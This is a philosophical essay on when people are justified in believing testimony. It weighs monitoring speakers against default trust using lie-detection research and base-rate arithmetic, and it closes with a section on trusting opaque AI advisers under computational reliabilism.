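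Finally, a recipient may have evidence that she can't put into words at all, not even by saying that she can tell. Lackey requires positive reasons but apparently not the ability to state them. Perrine, in *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony*, notes that Lackey credits young children and even infants with appreciating such reasons. Madison, in *Internalism in the Epistemology of Testimony Redux*, defends a condition between Lackey's and Fricker's. On this view, a recipient's justification consists of the reasons she can reach by reflection. An adult who can become aware of a reason can usually put some of it into words, though the two abilities aren't quite the same. Burge, Goldberg and Henderson require none of these conditions.

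### The clairvoyant and the unnoticed monitor

The best-known argument for requiring more than a reliable process comes from Laurence BonJour (1980). He imagines Norman, who is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant about certain matters but has no evidence for or against the existence of such a power or his having it. Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly but without evidence, that the President is in New York City. BonJour thinks that Norman is irrational to believe this, because from his own point of view it is only a hunch. In *Unreliable Testimony*, Fricker describes such a process as reliable although its reliability is "wholly unrepresented within the agent's own epistemic perspective".

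Someone receiving testimony could be in Norman's position. Suppose the traveller has an unconscious monitor that detects every liar, but she doesn't know this. She finds herself believing some strangers and not others, without knowing why. If Norman is irrational, she seems to be too. But the argument supports only a weak requirement, because once she has learned that her impressions of people tend to be right, she is no longer like Norman, even if she still can't name a single cue.

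Goldman replied in a 1986 book that Norman has overlooked a reason for doubt. If he had a clairvoyant power, he would surely have noticed by now that his hunches kept coming true, and he hasn't. He ought to have thought of this, and it undermines his belief. The reply helps the monitoring account, because the ordinary traveller has no such reason for doubt. Nobody needs an explanation of how people notice that somebody is drunk or joking. But the reply also requires the believer to do more than use a process that works, since she must take account of considerations she ought to have thought of, whether or not she did.

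In her 2006 reply to Goldberg and Henderson, Fricker defended the demand for reasons differently. According to Graham, she took the main point of *Against Gullibility* to be that ordinary recipients do have adequate, non-circular reasons for trusting speakers. If so, showing that one can monitor without having reasons does not refute her. She also defined a gullible recipient as one with a policy "which fails to screen out false testimony" (quoted by Patrizio) in an environment where the risk of falsehood is large enough to matter.

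On that definition, Fricker can't use the charge of gullibility to show that anyone needs reasons. A monitor that screens out false testimony protects a recipient from gullibility whether or not she knows it is there, and Fricker later allows that an effective filter may operate entirely below awareness. To show that the recipient also needs reasons, Fricker needs a separate premise that a justified belief is one the believer can defend. Graham puts this premise first in his reconstruction of her case. Given the premise, the judgement that a speaker seems trustworthy both screens out liars and supplies the missing half of the recipient's defence.

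Graham accepts the premise as an account of "deluxe" justification but thinks it false of knowledge in general. He reports that Fricker conceded in 2024 that being able to give reasons and knowing through testimony might have very different requirements. That would be a large concession, because her original argument treated them as one issue. If the requirements do differ, someone could know where her hotel is without being able to say why she trusted the man who told her.

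### Lackey's alien diary

Lackey argues for requiring positive reasons without assuming that people must be able to defend their beliefs. In the case that Perrine quotes, Sam is walking through a forest when he sees an alien drop what appears to be a diary in English. The first page reports that tigers ate some of the author's companions while they were exploring Earth. Everything is as it appears, and the report is true and reliably written. Sam has no evidence against it, but Lackey thinks it would plainly be irrational for him to believe it. For all he knows, these aliens think it proper to deceive. They may write "Twenglish", which looks like English but uses the sign for negation to affirm things. Or the book may be their form of science fiction.

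Sam's case is a better test than the usual cases of blind trust. Lackey also imagines Quinn, who is so infatuated with Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin said. Kevin tells him, truthfully and on excellent evidence, that he is moving to Brooklyn. Lackey denies that Quinn knows this, but Quinn's fault is the same as Polyanna's, and a requirement to monitor would exclude him too. Sam may be perfectly alert and ready to stop at the first sign of anything wrong, so if he still shouldn't believe the diary, alertness is not enough.

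Perrine replies that Sam does have a defeater. Like most adults, Sam has learned many of the ways testimony can go wrong. He has also learned from experience that most of them are unlikely when the author is human, but he knows he has no experience of aliens. He therefore ought to doubt whether the diary is reliable, and a doubt that someone ought to have can defeat a belief even if they don't have it. If Sam had merely found the book and taken it for an ordinary explorer's diary, Perrine would say that he learned about the tigers from it.

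Patrizio argues similarly from a more ordinary case. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, Tracy reads an anonymous blogger's claim that it is a hoax to let governments install 5G stations, and believes it. She has no evidence either way. Patrizio proposes counting doubts that a recipient should have had as defeaters, which makes the default-acceptance account stricter than its critics suppose.

These replies work, but they bring default acceptance closer to the view it opposes. Lackey could say that Sam should doubt the diary because he has no evidence that alien diaries are reliable. Perrine holds that this lack of evidence produces a defeater only in combination with Sam's knowledge of how testimony goes wrong. He accepts that a reader too naive to know about lying could therefore learn from the diary what Sam can't. It seems odd that learning about deception should make knowledge harder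 to get, but the same thing happens to a driver who hears that the district is full of fake barns.

Lackey's own position, which she calls dualism, sets a condition for both the recipient and the speaker. The recipient needs positive reasons good enough to make it not irrational to rely on the speaker. Those reasons don't have to justify her belief on their own, because the speaker must also in fact be a reliable reporter. Sam's diary meets only the second condition, and a well-qualified fraud with excellent references would meet only the first.

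Some philosophers deny that the speaker's contribution affects how well justified the listener's belief is. Madison discusses two cases by Stephen Wright in which patients have equally good reasons to trust their doctors, and both doctors correctly diagnose a rash as condition A. The first patient's doctor can distinguish it from condition B, which looks similar, but the second patient's doctor has never heard of condition B. Wright thinks the first patient's belief is better justified. Madison thinks the patients are equally justified because they have been equally reasonable, and that the cases differ in some other way. A dualist could say that the second patient has done his part but his doctor hasn't.

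### Children, regress and forgotten evidence

*On testimonial knowledge and its functions* (Croce 2022) presents a dilemma adapted from John Greco. A theory of testimony seems to make knowledge too hard to get if it requires recipients to have independent evidence, and too easy if it doesn't. A small child whose parent says there is milk in the fridge surely knows that there is, despite having hardly any evidence about how reliable parents are. But a detective questioning an uncooperative witness surely can't accept the answers without further evidence.

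In 1994, Fricker had only a tentative answer about children. They learn to lie very early, so perhaps they also understand early that speakers may be untrustworthy. If her theory still seemed too demanding, she suggested, the mistake might be the idea that knowledge requires justification. The following year, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she exempted children who are still at a developmental stage. The exemption gives the right result but needs a rationale, because it is unclear why a four-year-old who can know about the milk without a defence should need one when she grows up. The best answer is probably that an adult who understands the risk of falsehood and ignores it is careless in a way that the child is not. But that is an argument for taking precautions, which include good monitoring.

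Greco proposes that the requirement depends on the purpose of the exchange. The rules are stricter when somebody brings new information into a community, as the detective does, than when a parent or teacher passes on what the community already has. Croce objects that whether information is new to a community depends on where one draws the community's boundary. The witness is only passing on what a member already knew if the detective and the witness both count as members of the city, and the teacher is bringing in something new if a class of pupils counts as a community by itself. Croce holds that reductionists and anti-reductionists can both handle these cases without Greco's distinction.

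A demand for defence may also never end. If the traveller defends her belief by saying that the man was trustworthy, a friend can ask her to defend that as well. Fricker has two ways to stop this. First, she allows beliefs from different sources to support one another, provided that the case for a speaker doesn't rest on that speaker's own word. Second, in Graham's reconstruction, she treats some beliefs as basic, so that "I saw it" is a complete answer. The judgement that someone seems trustworthy can be basic too, if it comes from a reliable capacity that works like perception. Default acceptance differs only in stopping earlier, at "I was told it". Fricker must therefore explain why that is too early, and she answers that what people say is too often false.

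Forgotten evidence is a harder problem for those who require accessible reasons. A patient may trust her doctor of twenty years for good reasons but be unable to recall a single diagnosis that proved correct. Goldman raised the general problem in 1979 and gave a sharper example in 1999. Sally once read in a respectable newspaper that broccoli is good for health. She still believes it but has forgotten where she read it, and Goldman thinks her belief is still justified. Defenders of accessible reasons can reply that Sally still has a reason, because she seems to remember that broccoli is healthy and knows that her memory and her choice of reading are usually good. But if she had read it in a disreputable tabloid and forgotten that, she could give the same defence, and Goldman thinks her belief would not be justified.

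A monitoring account can distinguish the two by how well Sally was filtering when she formed the belief. A reasons account based only on what she can say now has to treat them alike. Fricker's account need not be this limited, since she separates how someone first acquired a belief from what supports it now. But if she uses the history to tell good forgotten reasons from bad ones, the difference no longer depends on what the recipient can say.

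### Bootstrapping

Another risk of relying on track records is that someone may check a source only against itself. *Reliabilism Leveled* (Vogel 2000) describes a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her petrol gauge reads without knowing whether it is reliable, which in fact it is. Each time she looks, she forms one belief about the gauge, that it reads "full", and another about the tank, that it is full. She combines them and concludes that the gauge was right on that occasion. After many such occasions she infers that the gauge is reliable, although she has never looked in the tank. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*, and nearly everyone agrees that Roxanne's conclusion is unjustified.

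This is just as easy to do with testimony. Suppose a woman reads ten claims about vitamins on a website and marks each one as correct because she believes it. When a friend asks why she trusts the site, she sincerely answers that it has been right ten times out of ten, which is an articulable reason.

A little arithmetic shows what is wrong with it. Suppose there are two possibilities, equally likely at the start: the site is right 95 per cent of the time, or it is right half the time. If she had checked ten independent claims by some infallible method and found them all true, the odds in favour of the better site would have risen by a factor of

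(0.95 ÷ 0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 613

Her own method gives either kind of site ten marks out of ten, so the factor is 1 and the odds remain even. Michael Titelbaum has called this a no-lose investigation, because the result could not have counted against the source.

Vogel aimed his example at reliabilism, but it also threatens the monitoring account. If the woman is justified in believing each claim without having reasons to trust the site, and she can see what the site says, each step towards her conclusion seems legitimate. Monitoring helps a little, because her record is no longer certain to be perfect. A claim that conflicts with something she already knows will count as a miss. But she will count every falsehood she doesn't detect as a success, and she can't tell from the record how many of those there are.

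A defender of monitoring can reject the final inference. A reader may be justified in believing each claim without being justified in a verdict on the source, and here the reader would have reached much the same verdict if the site had been poor at vitamins but good at sounding plausible. This reply requires beliefs about sources, as well as beliefs in what they say, to meet a counterfactual condition. A reliabilist who counts only the share of true results can't give this reply so easily, because where most sources are good, bootstrapping will usually lead to the true conclusion that a source is good.

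Fricker's independence rule excludes the woman's record because it relies on the site's own word. But the rule covers speakers, and Fricker also lets a recipient cite her own ability to tell who is trustworthy. Suppose a manager interviews fifty people, judges from their manner which of them are honest, and never finds out whether he was right. He counts each judgement as correct, with only the judgement itself as evidence, and concludes from fifty successes that he can tell who is honest. If such judgements are basic, as they are in Graham's reconstruction, nothing obvious prevents him from using them as evidence of their own reliability.

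One could require him to have tested the ability before relying on it. Stewart Cohen (2002), in *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge*, explained why that is not a simple solution. If no source can give knowledge until somebody knows that it is reliable, it is hard to see how anyone could begin, since learning that would itself require a source. If some sources can give knowledge before anyone knows they are reliable, bootstrapping seems to follow. The problem arises for eyesight and memory as much as for testimony.

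Testimony can be checked independently in a way that sight as a whole cannot. The traveller can walk three blocks and see whether the hotel is there, and the manager could look up which of his fifty people he later had to dismiss. These checks rely on eyesight and records rather than on the man's word or the manager's impressions, so they could show that the man or the manager was wrong. Someone who says that a source has always been right, or that they can always tell, may never have made such a check.

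## Whether human monitoring works and whether it is needed

Psychologists have run this kind of check on the belief that people can tell when somebody is lying. In a typical experiment, volunteers watch short video clips of strangers and decide after each one whether the speaker was lying. The experimenter knows the answer and can therefore identify a volunteer's mistakes, even when the volunteer feels sure.

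### Lie-detection experiments

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 documents, in which 24,483 people judged 4,435 speakers. The judges had no training or equipment, had never met the speakers and had to decide immediately. They were right 54 per cent of the time, where guessing would have been right about 50 per cent of the time because usually half the statements were lies. They correctly classified 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies.

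In other words, they believed 61 per cent of true statements and 53 per cent of false ones. Discrimination, the difference between those two rates, was eight percentage points. Bond and DePaulo don't consider this trivial because, relative to how much judges differ from one another, it is larger than about 60 per cent of the effects that social psychologists have meta-analysed. But an effect that is easy to detect across thousands of judges can still be of little use to one person deciding whether to believe a stranger.

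*In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian, 2010) considers why people are so bad at detecting lies. Liars do tend to speak at a higher pitch, give fewer details and move their hands less, but these differences are small, vary between speakers and overlap little with the signs people look for. Graham describes a survey of 4,840 people in 75 countries about how liars behave. The worldwide stereotype, according to Bond and DePaulo, is of someone who fidgets and avoids eye contact, but neither habit seems related to lying. The stereotype also counts against some honest people, because speakers look more deceptive when they badly want to be believed.

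Levine, Park and McCornack showed in 1999 that accuracy also depends on how many of the statements are lies. As Herbert describes the experiment, two students recorded six true statements and six false ones. From these the researchers made three sequences of eight statements, containing two, four and six true ones. Judges were more accurate on sequences with more true statements.

The judges on the more honest sequence were right more often because people call most statements true whatever the mixture, not because they were better at spotting lies. Michaelian reports that judges in the 1999 research correctly identified, on average, 77.9 per cent of truths and 34.9 per cent of lies. At those rates, overall accuracy should be about 46, 56 and 67 per cent in the three conditions. A judge who called everything true would have scored 25, 50 and 75 per cent, beating the real judges on the most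 honest sequence.

*The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (Serota, Park and colleagues, 2014) found the same pattern in three experiments with 568 participants in total. The pattern held whether the judges questioned the speakers or only watched, and whether or not they already knew them. Levine concludes that an accuracy figure from one mixture of truths and lies doesn't carry over to another. The familiar 54 per cent figure therefore applies to situations in which half of what people say is a lie.

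### How many accepted claims are true

Someone who thinks a speaker is lying usually just doesn't form the belief. Michaelian therefore argues that overall accuracy is the wrong measure of how reliable testimony is as a source of belief. We need to know what share of the claims that a recipient *accepts* are true. Let *b* be the base rate, here the share of claims that are true. Let *h* be the share of true claims that the recipient accepts, and *f* the share of false claims that the recipient accepts. Then

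share of accepted claims that are true = *bh* ÷ (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The top line counts the true claims that are accepted, and the bottom line counts all accepted claims. For blind trust, *h* and *f* are both 1, so the formula reduces to *b*. A blind truster's beliefs are exactly as accurate as the claims they hear.

With the rates from Bond and DePaulo, *h* is 0.61 and *f* is 0.53. If we assume for now that speakers are never honestly mistaken, the results for 1,000 claims are:

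| Base rate | Accepted claims that are true: monitoring | Accepted claims that are true: blind trust | True claims rejected by monitoring | False claims accepted: monitoring | False claims accepted: blind trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53.5% | 50% | 195 | 265 | 500 |
| 75% | 77.5% | 75% | 293 | 133 | 250 |
| 90% | 91.2% | 90% | 351 | 53 | 100 |

Monitoring always gives a slightly more accurate set of beliefs, but it loses more truths as speakers become more honest. At a base rate of 90 per cent, the monitor avoids 47 falsehoods and rejects 351 truths, or between seven and eight truths for every lie caught. Michaelian similarly says that blind trust may be better overall if we care about forming many true beliefs as well as few false ones.

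The comparison is a little unfair to monitors, since it assumes that they would be as suspicious among honest people as they were in the laboratory. At the higher acceptance rates from 1999, they would reject fewer truths, 199, when 90 per cent of claims are true. Of the claims they accepted, 91.5 per cent would be true, which is still only 1.5 percentage points better than blind trust.

The formula is easier to interpret in terms of odds. Monitoring multiplies the odds that a claim is true by *h* ÷ *f*, which is about 1.15 with Bond and DePaulo's rates. Becoming more suspicious doesn't necessarily raise that number. If the monitor halved both acceptance rates, the ratio would stay the same and the monitor would just have fewer beliefs. That would be *blanket scepticism*, which means trusting all sources less, good and bad alike. Researchers found something close to this when they made listeners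 suspicious. The listeners caught more lies but disbelieved more truths, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

Honest mistakes reduce the benefit of monitoring further. A mistaken speaker has no lie to hide, so a monitor looking for signs of lying will presumably accept mistakes as often as truths. If 81 per cent of claims are true, 9 per cent are honest mistakes and 10 per cent are lies, then 82.1 per cent of the claims a monitor accepts will be true, compared with 81 per cent under blind trust.

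### Laboratories and ordinary life

Shieber (2012), in *Against Credibility*, concludes from the psychological evidence that philosophers should stop requiring recipients to monitor speakers. Fricker replies that the evidence applies only to laboratory conditions. She imagines researchers who send people through rooms full of holograms and trick mirrors, count their mistakes, and conclude that eyesight is unreliable. Their results would show only that it is unreliable in those rooms.

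Fricker's more important objection is that lie-detection experiments remove most of what people ordinarily rely on. A volunteer watching a stranger on video doesn't know whether the stranger has lied before or what he would gain by lying now. Bond and DePaulo excluded every study in which the judge already knew the speaker, which supports her objection. In another experiment, people obeyed someone in a guard's uniform more readily than someone in work clothes. Fricker defends this on the same grounds as trusting the man in oily overalls about a car.

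Grodniewicz answers that psychologists have also studied couples, friends, and parents with their children, who know one another's histories and motives. Many of these studies found that they were more confident than strangers but worse at detecting lies. Even in the studies with better results, accuracy did not exceed 65 per cent. Training improves accuracy only a little, and police officers do about as well as anyone else. He thinks Fricker would need to show why results about lie detection, unlike other results in social psychology, should apply only to the setting that produced them.

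These studies weaken Fricker's reply, but familiarity is an imperfect test of it, because her claim is about recipients who use what they know. A husband may know his wife's history well and still have no reason to think about her motives, and affection may make him less inclined to. A fairer test would give some listeners a fact about the speaker's interests and withhold it from others.

Michaelian describes a 2002 study in which Park and colleagues asked people how they had discovered a lie outside the laboratory. Other people's information played a part in about 52 per cent of cases and physical evidence in 31 per cent. The speaker's behaviour played a part in 11 per cent, and was enough by itself in only 2 per cent. People discovered fewer than 15 per cent of the lies while the speaker was telling them. The study could not count the lies that people never discovered, but it suggests that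 Fricker is right about the kind of information that matters. The problem for her view is that most of this information arrives after the recipient has formed the belief.

Michaelian uses this delay to argue that we can still get some knowledge from what we are told. He thinks knowledge requires sensitivity in Nozick's sense, meaning that the recipient wouldn't hold the belief if it were false. If a colleague says on Tuesday that he has posted a contract, you would believe him even if he hadn't, so your belief isn't sensitive. But if the contract hadn't arrived by Friday, the client would have rung to complain and you would have changed your mind. So if Friday comes without a call, your belief has become sensitive. A belief in a stranger's story about his childhood can't become sensitive this way, because nobody would tell you if the story were false.

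This depends on the recipient connecting the later evidence with the earlier claim. People often remember what they heard but forget who said it, so they may keep the beliefs they got from someone even after finding out that he is a liar. Michaelian mentions a "sleeper effect", in which people come to accept a claim some time after learning that its source was bad.

### Children and track records

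Young children can use an informant's past errors to judge new claims. Melissa Koenig, Fabrice Clément and Paul Harris reported the best-known experiment on this in 2004. Children aged three and four watched one adult name familiar objects correctly and another name them incorrectly. The two adults then gave different names for objects the children had never seen, and the experimenters recorded which name each child accepted.

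The children could identify the inaccurate adult without any cues from the adults' manner, so the experiment tested memory for a track record rather than an ability to read demeanour. The experimenters also asked the children which adult had been right or wrong. Children who consistently answered correctly went on to prefer the new names from the accurate adult, while the others trusted the two adults about equally.

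The children who monitored successfully could also point to the unreliable speaker, which is at least the beginning of an articulable reason. But it doesn't follow that they trusted the better informant because they could say who she was, since remembering the errors may have produced both the answer and the choice.

Later experiments repeated the main result but found differences with age. In a 2005 study by Koenig and Harris, four-year-olds preferred the accurate informant but three-year-olds did not do so reliably. When Pasquini and colleagues (2007) used less extreme records, four-year-olds preferred an informant who had been right 75 per cent of the time to one who had been right 25 per cent. Three-year-olds chose the better informant only when she had made no mistakes.

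These experiments show that people can discriminate between sources from an early age, but the task was much easier than most real situations. The children already knew what the familiar objects were called, so they could see at once who was wrong. They also had two informants, so they could reject the bad one and still get an answer. A traveller with only one stranger to ask has neither advantage. If his directions sound plausible, she has no record of his accuracy to judge him by until she has walked the three blocks.

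### Filtering as deterrence

Grodniewicz accepts that filtering rarely stops a listener from believing a particular lie, but he thinks it works over the long run by making people less inclined to lie. Dan Sperber gave Michaelian the same reply in 2013. If some listeners sometimes discover a lie, perhaps weeks later, the liar risks losing the trust of everybody who hears about it. Most speakers therefore have a reason to be honest even with listeners who couldn't catch them. The argument also covers people who bluff about things they don't know, since they may lose their reputation when somebody checks.

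In surveys from several countries, people report telling one or two lies a day on average, and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. This is hard to turn into a base rate because nobody knows how many true things an average person says in a day. Grodniewicz also admits that rare lying could have causes other than vigilant listeners.

His best evidence comes from Abeler and colleagues, who combined 429 experiments with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. In such experiments, a participant rolls a die and reports the number, and the experimenter pays more for higher numbers without seeing the roll. Participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Abeler and colleagues explain that people want both to be honest and to look honest. The wish to look honest fits the deterrence theory, because looking honest matters only if somebody is paying attention.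 The wish to be honest suggests that many people would tell the truth even if nobody were, although they may have learned to do so from parents who punished lying.

Deterrence also fails where few people check. Grodniewicz discusses Shieber's examples of popular political forecasters, who are often wrong but keep their audiences, and of scientific results that other researchers can't replicate. He replies that deterrence only has to be good enough to keep most testimony true. That is reasonable for testimony on average, but it doesn't help someone who gets most of her testimony from political forecasters.

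If the theory is right, filtering matters a great deal, but no individual recipient has to do it well. Grodniewicz concludes that everyone, even someone like Polyanna, has a default entitlement to believe what people tell them, because they belong to a community that filters. On this view, individuals are right to accept what they are told by default, partly because most people don't do so.

### The redundancy challenge

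Herbert argues that a reliabilist has no good reason to require monitoring. He imagines a jar of 90 red marbles and 10 blue ones. If you inspect each marble before taking it, you will tend to pick red ones, but you would also do so with your eyes shut. If all you want is a tendency to pick red, the inspection is redundant. He thinks the same is true of testimony, since most speakers tell the truth.

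He supports this last claim by appealing to social norms. A person who lies to a friend typically feels guilty, the friend feels resentful on finding out, and others disapprove. These reactions are evidence of a norm of truth-telling, and they pressure speakers to follow it. Many people also come to care about honesty for its own sake, so they tell the truth even when nobody could catch them lying. This shows that honesty is common. Showing that what people say is usually true takes a further argument, because an honest speaker can still be wrong.

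Herbert then presents defenders of monitoring with a dilemma that Michaelian had already described. If most speakers are honest, monitoring is reliable, but so is blind trust. If many are dishonest, both are unreliable. Either way, monitoring doesn't turn an unreliable process into a reliable one.

This is almost exactly right for the people in the experiments. Suppose a process must yield at least 90 per cent true beliefs to count as reliable. Blind trust meets that standard when at least 90 per cent of claims are true. With Bond and DePaulo's rates, monitoring meets it when at least 88.7 per cent are true, so monitoring makes the difference only between 88.7 and 90 per cent. But a better monitor, who accepted 90 per cent of truths and 30 per cent of lies, would meet the standard when only 75 per cent of claims were true. Between 75 and 90 per cent, this monitor would be reliable and a blind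 truster would not. The dilemma therefore depends on how bad people are at telling truths from lies, and Fricker thinks laboratory experiments exaggerate this. Someone who agrees with her could still be persuaded by the marbles example, but only for environments where nearly everything people say is true.

### The most reliable process

A reliabilist could reply that monitoring is *more* reliable than blind trust, even where both are reliable enough. Herbert says this makes monitoring preferable but not necessary. For example, Fatima asks Katya what she had for dinner three nights ago, and Katya says pasta. Fatima would be less likely to be mistaken if she also checked Katya's food diary. But if Katya remembers correctly, Fatima surely knows the answer without checking.

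Monitoring would be necessary only if a justified belief had to come from the most reliable process available. Herbert raises two objections to this rule. If the best process were right 5 per cent of the time and the others 3 per cent, beliefs from the 5 per cent process would count as justified. Requiring the process to be reliable in its own right as well easily fixes this. The second objection is harder to avoid. If shops began to sell spectacles that worked better than healthy eyes, nobody without them would be justified in believing what they saw. Similarly, people who carry a calculator in their phone could no longer learn anything by mental arithmetic.

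These objections seem decisive against the rule as stated. But a defender of monitoring might point out that Katya's diary, the spectacles and the calculator all take some effort to use, whereas monitoring is mostly automatic. The defender could limit the rule to processes that the person already has and that take no effort to run. Fatima would then be free to ignore the diary.

But Polyanna doesn't violate this version of the rule. If suspicion never occurs to her, she can't monitor, and blind trust may well be the best process she has. The rule would apply only to people who can monitor but don't. There can't be many of them if Herbert is right that people can't forget to monitor the way they might forget to check for their keys.

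Goldman's original theory, which Herbert quotes, contains a more modest condition, that the person had no other reliable process available that would have led them *not* to hold the belief. This correctly rules against a traveller who smells drink on a man's breath and believes him anyway. But if the man is sober and truthful, monitoring him would have found nothing, so the condition permits her to believe him without it. Goldman's condition therefore explains why people should respond to warning signs when there are some, but not why, when there are none, it must be true that they would have responded to them.

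### Credit for being right

Virtue reliabilists hold that people know something only if they got it right through their own ability and not by luck. Monitoring looks like the relevant ability, since a blind truster seems lucky that the speaker was honest. Herbert replies that comprehension is an ability too. Beginners in a foreign language often form false beliefs from true testimony because they misunderstand it, and they improve with practice. A blind truster who understands what an honest speaker says has therefore used a skill to arrive at the truth.

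This reply is only partly convincing. Comprehension explains why the traveller believes that the hotel is three blocks away rather than five, but not why that belief is true, since she would have understood a liar just as well. Virtue reliabilists want an ability that tends to produce true beliefs, and comprehension does so only if somebody else has already made sure that what she hears is true.

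Monitoring may not deserve much more of the credit, though. When 90 per cent of claims are true, people who monitor as well as Bond and DePaulo's judges owe most of their success to the speakers' honesty. If a recipient can know something only when she is right mainly because of her own ability, then hardly anyone learns much from testimony. If a smaller contribution is enough, it is hard to see why understanding the speaker shouldn't count.

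Herbert accepts that his argument may allow Polyanna to know things, provided she lives among honest people. Anyone who can't accept this has to find a fault in her other than lack of knowledge. He suggests that she may be irrational, or that her lack of suspicion may be a vice because it shows too little interest in the truth. He also leaves open the possibility that rationality requires checking for coherence, which would support Goldberg's kind of monitoring for a different reason. But a reliabilist who makes any of these criticisms has conceded that reliability isn't all that matters.

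### Safety and changing environments

Herbert measures reliability by how often beliefs turn out to be true. The argument changes if knowledge instead requires *safety*, meaning that the recipient couldn't easily have formed a similar false belief. Suppose one claim in a hundred at Ella's first school is a lie, and the liars always blush. A pupil who trusts everyone will be right 99 per cent of the time, but could easily have believed one of the lies. Ella would have noticed the blush, so here monitoring makes her beliefs safe, which a high base rate of true claims can't do.

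Safety therefore answers the redundancy challenge in principle, but it helps most people little in practice. Bond and DePaulo's judges believed more than half the lies they heard. Unless most people's friends lie much less skilfully than the speakers in the experiments, most people's beliefs will usually fail the safety test whether they monitor or not. Fricker herself doubts that knowledge requires safety. Michaelian's sensitivity condition gives a similar result, since monitors and blind trusters alike would usually have missed a lie at the time. Monitors have an advantage later, if they are more willing than Polyanna to change their minds when the client rings.

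It also seems important that honest environments don't always stay honest. A blind truster who moves to a worse environment will keep believing everybody and won't notice the change. Someone who watches only for fidgeting will do little better. If the share of true claims falls from 90 to 50 per cent, the accuracy of the claims they accept falls from about 91 to 54 per cent. Someone who keeps track of which sources turn out to be wrong can recover. Suppose half of what she hears comes from a source that is right 90 per cent of the time and half from one that is right 50 per cent of the time. If she believes both, 70 per cent of her beliefs will be true. Once she learns to ignore the worse source, that rises to 90 per cent, although she will miss truths that only that source would have told her.

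A reliabilist can agree that this is a good reason to monitor and still deny that it affects justification today. The blind truster's method is faulty before she moves only if a method must be robust in Fricker's sense, and so reliable in less honest places too. Robustness is a reasonable standard for choosing which method to teach a child, but it seems too strict as a condition on knowledge. Few people think someone's eyesight must also work in fog before she can know what she sees on a clear day.

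The base rate can also change *because* people stop monitoring. Herbert's own explanation of honesty relies partly on resentment, disapproval and lost reputation, which liars face only if someone discovers the lie. In a community made up entirely of Polyannas, liars would face no penalty except their own consciences, and there would probably be more of them. One person can usually stop monitoring without acquiring many more false beliefs, partly because other people are still finding out who lied.

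## When people rely on an AI adviser they cannot see into

Someone who trusts a neighbour's word gets some protection from other people's watchfulness, because a neighbour caught lying may lose friends. It is less clear what protects a nurse who asks a hospital's AI adviser for a chemotherapy dose and gets a number. An *AI adviser* is an AI system whose answers a person uses to form beliefs or make decisions. If the nurse had asked a pharmacist, she could have noticed him hesitate, or asked how he got the figure and judged whether he knew his subject. With the AI system she has fewer signs to go on, and even the engineers who built it usually can't work out in detail how it arrived at the number.

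### Epistemic opacity

In 2009, the philosopher Paul Humphreys defined a process as *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know all the elements of the process that matter for justifying its result. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, explains that Humphreys was contrasting such processes with mathematical proof. A mathematician can justify a theorem by going through its proof, deciding which steps matter and checking them, but nobody can do the same for every step of a large computation.

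Opacity of this kind is relative to a person, and learning can often remove it. A hospital scanner may be opaque to the patient inside it but not to its designer. *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen, 2023) concerns a stronger kind, which Humphreys also defined. A process is *essentially* opaque to people if, being human, they could never know all its relevant elements. Humphreys thought that computers create this opacity because they are so fast, and that a computation slow enough for a person to examine each step would be transparent in principle. That is more plausible for a simulation whose equations scientists wrote than for a neural network, because someone who had checked every multiplication in a network might still have no idea why its answer was a good one.

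Opacity alone can't be a sufficient reason to distrust an AI adviser, since the nurse can't see into the pharmacist's brain either. Even Fricker, who wants recipients to be able to defend their trust, asks only about a speaker's sincerity and competence, and people judge both from the outside. But the nurse has spent her life learning to judge people this way, and much of what she has learned may not apply to software.

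### Computational reliabilism

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) proposed that scientists can justify their belief in the results of an opaque computation without seeing into it. They adapted Goldman's process reliabilism to computer simulations and called the result *computational reliabilism*. On this view, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it yields trustworthy results most of the time.

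Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the view to medicine, using an imaginary system called dose-AI that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Medical staff are justified in trusting a dose because dose-AI is reliable, and four kinds of indicator support the claim that it is:

- *Verification and validation.* Developers verify a system by comparing its output with known solutions, and validate it by comparing its output with experimental data.
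- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers find out whether a result reflects the core of the model or only some artefact, such as a poor idealisation.
- *A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.* Methods that work tend to survive in engineering, and competent programmers learn from the failures.
- *Expert knowledge.* Specialists judge whether the system and its results make sense.

Developers can try to make an opaque system more transparent by attaching a second program that displays which features led to an answer, such as the size, shape and colour of a mole classified as cancerous. Durán and Jongsma object that the user then needs a reason to believe the display, since the second program may leave out something relevant and is usually opaque too. Such displays can still be useful. One could test the second program by changing the colour of the mole in the picture and seeing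 whether the diagnosis changes as the display implies. But that would be a validation test, so it would support the explanation in the same way that computational reliabilism supports the diagnosis. Durán and Jongsma accept transparency as one more indicator of reliability.

*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends the view to machine learning and sorts the indicators into three groups. *Technical performance* includes accuracy, error rates and the handling of data. *Computer-based scientific practice* concerns whether the developers have built accepted concepts and theories into the system, with help from experts in the field. The *social construction of reliability* covers other researchers' attempts to replicate the results and their arguments about them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, researchers used the BenevolentAI system to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as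 a treatment. Other scientists then pointed out that the drug could expose patients with weak immune systems to other viruses, and the researchers largely accepted this limit on the system's advice.

Durán's main example of misplaced confidence is a neural network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from their faces. It was right about 95 per cent of the time on more than 1,850 identity photographs. Durán argues that this accuracy did not justify believing its classifications, because Wu and Zhang had not connected the network to any theory or evidence about crime.

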